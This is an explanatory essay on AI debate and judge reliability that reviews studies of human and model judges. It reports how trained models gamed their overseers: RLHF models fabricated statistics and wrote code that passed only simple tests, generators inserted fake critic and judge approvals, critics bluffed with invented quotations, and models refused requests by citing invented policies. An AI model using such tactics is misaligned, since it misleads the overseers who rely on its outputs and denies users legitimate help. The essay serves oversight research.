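If five judges vote independently and each is right 61% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time. If a misleading cue reduces each judge's accuracy to 41%, the majority's accuracy falls to 33%. With 25 judges, the majority would be right 87% of the time without the cue and 18% with it. Majority voting therefore improves accuracy when each judge is right more than half the time and reduces it when each is right less than half the time.

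The second condition, that judges err independently, matters as much as the first. Suppose the more confident debater argues the true side in half of the debates and the false side in the other half, and this confidence sways every novice judge in the same way. Each judge is then right 78% of the time in the first kind of debate and 41% in the second, or about 60% overall. With independent errors, a majority vote of five judges who were each right 60% of the time would be right 68% of the time. But these five are right 93% of the time when confidence favours the true side and 33% when it favours the false side. That averages 63%, so the panel gains 3 points over a single judge instead of 8.

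A panel of judges also changes the rewards for a debater. The device in the detective experiment would have raised an evenly matched debater's share of verdicts from 50% to nearly 59% with one judge, and to about 66% with five equally susceptible judges. A panel would therefore almost double the reward for using the device. It would also increase the reward for arguments that are better because they are true, so whether a panel helps depends on which of the two sways individual judges more.

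Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes in his talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that juries of people oversee debates. He argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and that a jury helps only if its members' blind spots differ. If the members share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it. A useful jury would therefore mix people who respond to different things, such as one who distrusts jargon and another who is impressed by jargon but not by length.

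Carro and colleagues tested panels by combining the answers of several judges. The accuracy of majority verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges had more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final accuracy in any of their experiments with people.

These results are close to what the theorem predicts. The percentages are consistent with 72 panels of about three people each. Three independent judges who are each right 61% of the time should reach 66% by majority, and the actual panels reached 62.5%. Part of the gain of nearly 20 points comes from the low starting point, because voting also amplified the judges' mistaken first impressions and pushed the panels further below 50%. After the debate, weighted and unweighted voting differed by two panels out of 72, which is too few to show that weighting helps.

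There is still a good reason to weight votes. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei note in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that an optimal weighting exists if we know how competent each reviewer is. For independent judges, the standard weight is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's probability of being right. A judge who is right 75% of the time gets about two and a half times the weight of one who is right 61% of the time. A judge who is right 41% of the time gets a negative weight, so her vote counts for the other side. Designers could estimate p from debates whose answers they know.

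Confidence can stand in for p when it tracks accuracy, as it did in Carro's experiments, where judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. But weighting by confidence could backfire if a debater learned to make judges confident in a false answer. The freelancers in Recchia's study grew more confident in wrong answers after doing research, so a judge's confidence can come from having found little rather than from understanding.

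Discussion did not clearly improve accuracy in the same experiments. Groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models, one arguing for each answer, and accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Deliberation did help the mock jurors in the adapted PCB case, but a lawyer had already pointed out specific flaws that they could explain to each other. People who have read only two competing assertions may not have any such flaws to discuss.

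### What a verdict reveals about the route

The experiments measure how often judges are right, not why they chose as they did. Two judges could both be right 62% of the time for different reasons. The first, from the earlier formula, can follow the argument in 30% of debates and guesses in the rest. The second never follows the argument and always picks the more confident debater. The difference matters if their verdicts are used for training. If debaters with false answers learned to sound surer, so that the more confident debater was right only 35% of the time, the second judge's accuracy would drop to 35%, while the first judge's would stay at 62%.

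Liu and colleagues collected 242 explanations from judges and found that those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Attending to physical evidence may help judges reach the truth, in which case designers could direct their attention to it. But the study used only four stories, and in some of them the physical evidence may have pointed clearly to the culprit. The explanations, like jurors' accounts of their verdicts, may also leave out what actually decided the judgments.

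Changing one thing in the debate while keeping the rest fixed is more informative. The detective experiment did this for rhetorical devices and showed that they affect verdicts. It didn't show that judges ignored the arguments, since a judge can weigh the evidence and still lean a little towards the longer speech. In Khan's experiment, picking the most persuasive of sixteen versions helped the true side more than the false side. If the judges had responded only to style, it should have helped both about equally, so they must have responded to something connected with the truth, at least where they were language models and the debaters could quote the story.

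A model that argues for a falsehood may hedge more or give vaguer examples, and a judge could notice this without understanding the subject. Developers train current models to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues note that such models tend to argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to keep to their assigned positions, because models with this training might otherwise drift towards agreement. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* notes that people can judge how trustworthy an expert's message is from surface features such as tone and confidence, and asks whether AI models give similar signals.

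If peripheral cues help a novice judge tell which debater is right, it makes sense for the novice to use them for now. But training a debater to win would teach it to argue falsehoods better. Some of the accuracy in AI debate experiments may therefore come from debaters that have had little practice at lying.

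## Language-model judges and training to win

Most of the debaters described so far had never trained against the judges they faced. Training reinforces whatever wins. Suppose a model pads 1% of its replies, and padded replies win 59% of debates while plain ones win 50%. If each round of training makes each kind of reply more common in proportion to its wins, the odds of padding grow by a factor of 1.18 per round. The model pads about half of its replies after 28 rounds and 99% after 56. In real training, padding would spread more slowly as the opponent, a copy of the same model, learned to pad too. Each side would then win half of its debates again, so the win rate wouldn't reveal the change.

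True arguments become more common in the same way if they win more often, so the outcome depends on which advantage is larger and which is easier for the model to learn.

### Training for human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model for approval makes it better or only more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train one model to predict people's ratings, then train a second model to get high predicted ratings from the first. The second model has no opponent, so the set-up resembles a single adviser rather than a debate.

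One task used the reading test from Khan and colleagues' debates. The model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers and editors, could read the full passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions.

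For the reading task, the researchers trained the model with either of two predictors of human ratings. One was trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' replies. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

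| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing, even though they had the passage.

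Lack of effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Both the original and the trained model invented evidence. Some of the original model's evidence was nonsensical, and it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the model invented statistics that evaluators found convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers were internally consistent. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full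 set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

In the ELM's terms, training lowered the evaluators' ability to scrutinise the code and reduced the reliability of the cue they fell back on, which was whether the code passed simple tests. Passing a simple test is decent evidence that an ordinary program works, but much weaker evidence after training has selected programs for passing simple tests. Measurements of a cue's validity made before training can therefore be badly out of date afterwards.

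Wen and colleagues used small models, and they didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time, so the experiment doesn't show how much expertise would have helped. But when they rewarded the model for being correct, it misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the main cause.

### Adding a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge stayed the same throughout training. One round went as follows:

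1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything the two have written for it and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The generator's reward is the share of the eight votes in its favour, and the critic's is the rest.

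The same model played both generator and critic under different prompts and learned from both roles. In the comparison condition, the generator trained without a critic. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

To see whether the generator was exploiting the judge, they tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth:

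MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP count the correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and TN and FN count the incorrect and correct ones it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 10 of the 30 incorrect ones. The generator's average reward is 0.73 and the MCC is 0.58. If the generator then learns to get 68 correct and 25 incorrect solutions accepted, its reward rises to 0.93 and the MCC falls to 0.25, although the generator is right no more often than before.

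Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the generator's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the generator kept its peak accuracy. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small and rests on three training runs without a critic and four with one. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it counts repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The stability matters more, because on problems with no known answers a developer couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and stop training there. However, the debate runs also used a learning rate four times lower, which might itself have delayed the exploitation.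 A run without a critic at the same low rate would show how much of the stability came from the critic.

### What the generator learned without an opponent

Without a critic, the generator learned to write as if its solutions had already been reviewed. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to the top of a pile one at a time for a secretary to type. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the letters that remain after lunch, given that letter 8 has already been typed. The generator answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 arrives straight after lunch and is typed first. But letter 9 may already be done, or may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, so the correct answer is 704. The solution also included imagined remarks from the critic, who could find no flaws, and from a judge, who found the logic clean. The real judge repeated the generator's steps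 and accepted the answer.

By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained this kind of impersonation, and by 60%, almost all of them did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Training on only a fifth of the problems made the exploitation happen faster. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be similar across all questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each. Training therefore favours cues over good arguments, since a model can reuse a phrase the judge trusts on any problem but has to work out a good argument afresh each time.

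With a critic, the generator no longer impersonated the judge, though it still took shortcuts. The judge checked the solution and the critique step by step. In one problem, the generator found a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic replied, within its 100-word limit, that if the quantity did, an equation in the solution would have only one real root instead of the three it needs. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed. In another case, the critic invented an objection to a correct solution, and the judge checked the objection and rejected it.

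### A critic that wins by length

These results depended on a word limit. In preliminary experiments without one, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long text by writing longer and longer critiques, and it soon won on almost every problem, whether the solution was right or wrong. A generator that always loses can't learn from its reward, because correct and incorrect solutions receive the same low reward.

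Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits stopped the critic from dominating in this way, and the runs reached similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, turned to other cues such as bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated, though the generator's accuracy remained stable.

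The 150-word cap limited how far the critic could exploit the judge's weakness, though the debate was still asymmetrical because the generator's solution had no word limit. A critic with 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error to a judge who needs a longer explanation. This would probably be a bigger problem in a policy debate, where one false step seldom defeats the whole case.

Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge by default unless designers restrict them. They tried two ways of helping the judge without an opponent, and both did worse than the ordinary baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the generator exploited it faster, so merely showing the judge an alternative answer didn't protect it. When the generator had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

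### Weaker judges and true critiques

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and keeping its written answers under fifty words. The critic then relied on bluffs. It invented quotations, falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capitals. The judge was easily swayed, even though its prompt had told it to ignore persuasive language and assess the critique sceptically, so the instruction didn't make up for the lost reasoning.

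Letting the generator reply to the critique partly fixed this. Training with a reply under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as training without one under the stronger judge. The generator's replies also used capitals and accusations, but the judge went back to looking at mathematical details. Adding a reply had made no difference with the stronger judge.

Another experiment tested whether a critic can learn to be both persuasive and honest. The researchers rewarded the critic for moving the judge to the correct verdict, which meant supporting correct solutions as well as attacking wrong ones. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly instead, it learned to do so reasonably well, so lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or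 the judge too resistant to changing its verdict.

The judge in these experiments could solve about two thirds of the problems alone, so it was not a novice like the judge in the dispute over Lemma 23.8. It could therefore check many critiques, which probably helped the honest ones.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Debate training doesn't always keep the judge reliable. Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and exploitation of the judge got worse.

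Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the set-up. Wells's model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training, so it had little left to learn, and Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited how long it could reason. Kenton's model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. This explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in the models and the training method. Both results show that accuracy can rise while a critic learns to mislead the judge, as do the bluffs before the weakened judge.

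A designer might hope to avoid this by choosing a judge that is strong relative to the debaters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether this relative strength matters or only the judge's own ability. He trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems, using various judges and no critic.

In most combinations, the judge accepted more answers while the model's accuracy stayed flat or fell. The weakest judge, which had 1 billion parameters, accepted 62% of the smaller model's answers on fresh problems at the start and practically all of them by the end, while that model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

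Wang measured how far each judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from its starting rate towards 100%. It rose less for judges that were initially better at scoring correct answers above incorrect ones (a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations). The judge's lead over the model was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.30 that could be due to chance.

How quickly models learned to exploit their judges also gave little support to the idea that a judge's lead matters. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a bigger lead over the smaller model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger one, so it should have held out at least as long if the lead were what mattered. Instead, training took it halfway towards accepting every wrong answer about 3.5 times sooner. But with 12 combinations, Wang couldn't formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its lead. Nearly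 all his judges were at least as large as the models they judged, whereas debate is meant for the opposite case. Kenton's weakened judge doesn't settle the matter either, because weakening a judge lowers both its ability and its lead.

Size alone is a poor basis for choosing a judge. Three judges from different developers, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ended up 37%, 67% and 85% of the way towards accepting every wrong answer from the same small model.

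A strong judge accepted one answer that contained an addition error. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the model added these up to 31 instead of 41, though every earlier step was correct. A critic could have pointed out the error in one line, and even a judge who knew no mathematics beyond addition could have checked it.

### Order, length, authority and tone

Language-model judges also respond to features that have nothing to do with training. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked models to compare two answers, then asked again with the order reversed. A consistent judge should prefer the same answer both times. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the model that judged Kenton's debates, gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of 1,120 pairs. Two smaller models were inconsistent on 44.4% and 76.2%.

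Judges were inconsistent about three times as often when the answers were close in quality. Even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the hard cases. This resembles the prediction that cues decide more verdicts when the arguments leave a judge undecided. In a debate, two copies of one model will often produce close answers. Showing each debate in both orders and averaging the verdicts would remove much of the problem with little extra work, provided the debaters write simultaneously and neither speech answers the other. Human judges in the same study were inconsistent too, on about a third of complex comparisons.

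The evidence on length is less uniform than Kenton's runaway critic suggests. In one of Wang's combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge averaged 186 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and the others averaged 183. Fluent working with a mistake in it was therefore enough to fool the judge there, without much difference in length.

The clearest example of false authority is in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, by Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026). The researchers used a large model as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges reasoned before scoring and others scored immediately. The researchers then trained other models to get high scores from each judge.

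Models trained under judges without reasoning soon earned higher scores from their own judge and lower ones from the large model. Models trained under reasoning judges scored well with both by refusing the user's request, claiming it broke a usage policy they had invented, and adding an assessment that praised the refusal. One of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1, another strong model.

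The trick combines an appeal to authority with a ready-made verdict, like the imagined reviews in the mathematics solutions. More reasoning made the judges more useful in training but didn't stop them from rewarding an invented policy. In a debate, an opponent could point out that no such policy exists, but the judge would need a way to check who was right.

### Arguments that win and arguments that rate well

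A judge's verdict may also depend on what the judge already believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 moral and contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They first asked four models each question several times and in different words, and kept only the questions that every model answered consistently. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

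All four models won more often when they argued for their stated beliefs. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it preferred those that went against the model's stated belief. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, and found that they used more evidence and attacked the opponent more.

In the attitude experiments, strong arguments were persuasive by definition, but here strength and persuasiveness did not go together. The researchers suggest that arguing against one's beliefs may take more effort and produce more elaborate text, as lying sometimes does in people, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that different models measured the two, since Claude judged whole debates while GPT-5 rated arguments outside them.

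The judge's own opinions may also explain part of the advantage in wins. Across repeated debates on a question, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, largely regardless of who was arguing. If the judge and the debaters learned similar views from similar training text, a debater defending its own view was often defending the judge's view too. One side of a question may also be easier to argue. Because these questions have no agreed answers, the experiment can't show whether believing a claim helps a debater when the claim is true.

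When the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying, the second also won significantly more often in five of the six pairings. Speaking last could be an unfair advantage, or the chance to rebut could produce better arguments.

Because winning a debate is different from being rated well, using ratings as feedback carries a risk for designers. A judge who scores clarity, relevance and evidence separately may reward the debater who is working harder to defend something it doesn't believe.

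### When a critic helps a weaker model judge

In Carro and colleagues' later study, human judges gained from debate, but weaker AI models did not correct their judgments in the same way. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that the result depends on the pair of models. In their experiment without training, a stronger model proposed answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a second copy of it argued that each answer was right or wrong, and a weaker model judged. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone.

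They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies incorrect ones. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Gain from a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
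| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt but remained significant. The last two results could easily be zero. Debate helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers, and nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first message.

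Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats its statement as a claim to check, not as testimony to summarise. Checking an alleged bug is close to the central route, because the judge scrutinises an argument, while reporting that the critic disagrees is close to the peripheral route, because the judge relies on a source.

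But both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the study can't show which one matters. Where the critic was no better than the judge, checking its claims might have helped little anyway. The reviewers could also rely only on the judges' written reasons, and the debaters had not trained to beat these judges. Kenton's weakened judge benefited from a reply to the critique during training, whereas Elasky's judges gained nothing from later turns without training.

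### Whether a language model has two routes

What the ELM calls ability has fairly clear counterparts in a language model, such as its skill at the task and how much it may reason before answering. Motivation is harder to match, because nobody can raise a model's stake in the outcome, and an instruction to be careful only changes its input.

Reasoning length is an imperfect measure of elaboration, because a judge can write 3,000 words that repeat the generator's steps without checking any of them. Length is still easier to control than human thought, since a researcher can run the same debate under different limits.

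A proper test would vary at least three things independently:

- **Argument quality.** One version of a solution is sound and the other has a flawed step. The researchers establish this by checking the mathematics, not by asking which version judges like.
- **Cues.** The sound side or the flawed side gets extra length, an invented authority, emphatic type or the last word, and in some debates neither does.
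- **Reasoning budget.** The same judge sees each debate with no reasoning, some reasoning and a lot.

It would also need problems of varying difficulty, so that researchers could tell a judge that lacks time from one that lacks knowledge. Extra reasoning should help the judge that lacks time much more.

| How the judge works | Influence of the flaw as reasoning increases | Influence of the cue as reasoning increases |
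|---|---|---|
| Something like two routes | Rises | Falls |
| A fixed preference for the cue | Rises | Stays the same |
| Reasoning that justifies the cue | Changes little | Rises |

Measuring a cue's influence by the change in win percentage could be misleading. A cue that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of a verdict (the logarithm of the odds) would raise a side's chance of winning from 50% to 69%, but from 95% to only 98%. If extra reasoning makes the arguments decisive, the cue will therefore seem to matter less even though its weight hasn't changed. Researchers should compare log-odds instead, or compare debates in which the arguments leave the judge about equally undecided.

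Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge's reasoning and found that bluffs succeeded more often. This fits the ELM, but the critics also adapted to the weaker judge. Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent, which looks more like a fixed preference.

A bias that models and people share, such as a preference for long answers, wouldn't show that they judge answers by the same process. Models learn from text that people wrote and often from people's ratings. If raters favour longer replies, a model can learn to favour them on every question, easy or hard, with no trade-off between thinking about the arguments and relying on cues such as length.

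The distinctive evidence for the ELM was that extra weak arguments helped when students had little at stake and hurt when they had a lot at stake, not that people preferred longer messages. Researchers could test for a similar reversal in a language-model judge by adding weak arguments to one side and checking whether they help that side when the judge reasons little and hurt it when the judge reasons a lot.

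How a judge reaches its verdict matters because two judges can agree on ordinary text and then respond very differently to text that training has optimised. In the Meta experiment by Liu and colleagues, judges with and without reasoning agreed almost equally well with the large model on a fixed set of answers. The difference in how they could be exploited appeared only when models were trained against them. Similarly, a model that accurately predicts human verdicts on today's debates could start to disagree with people once debaters are trained to win its vote.
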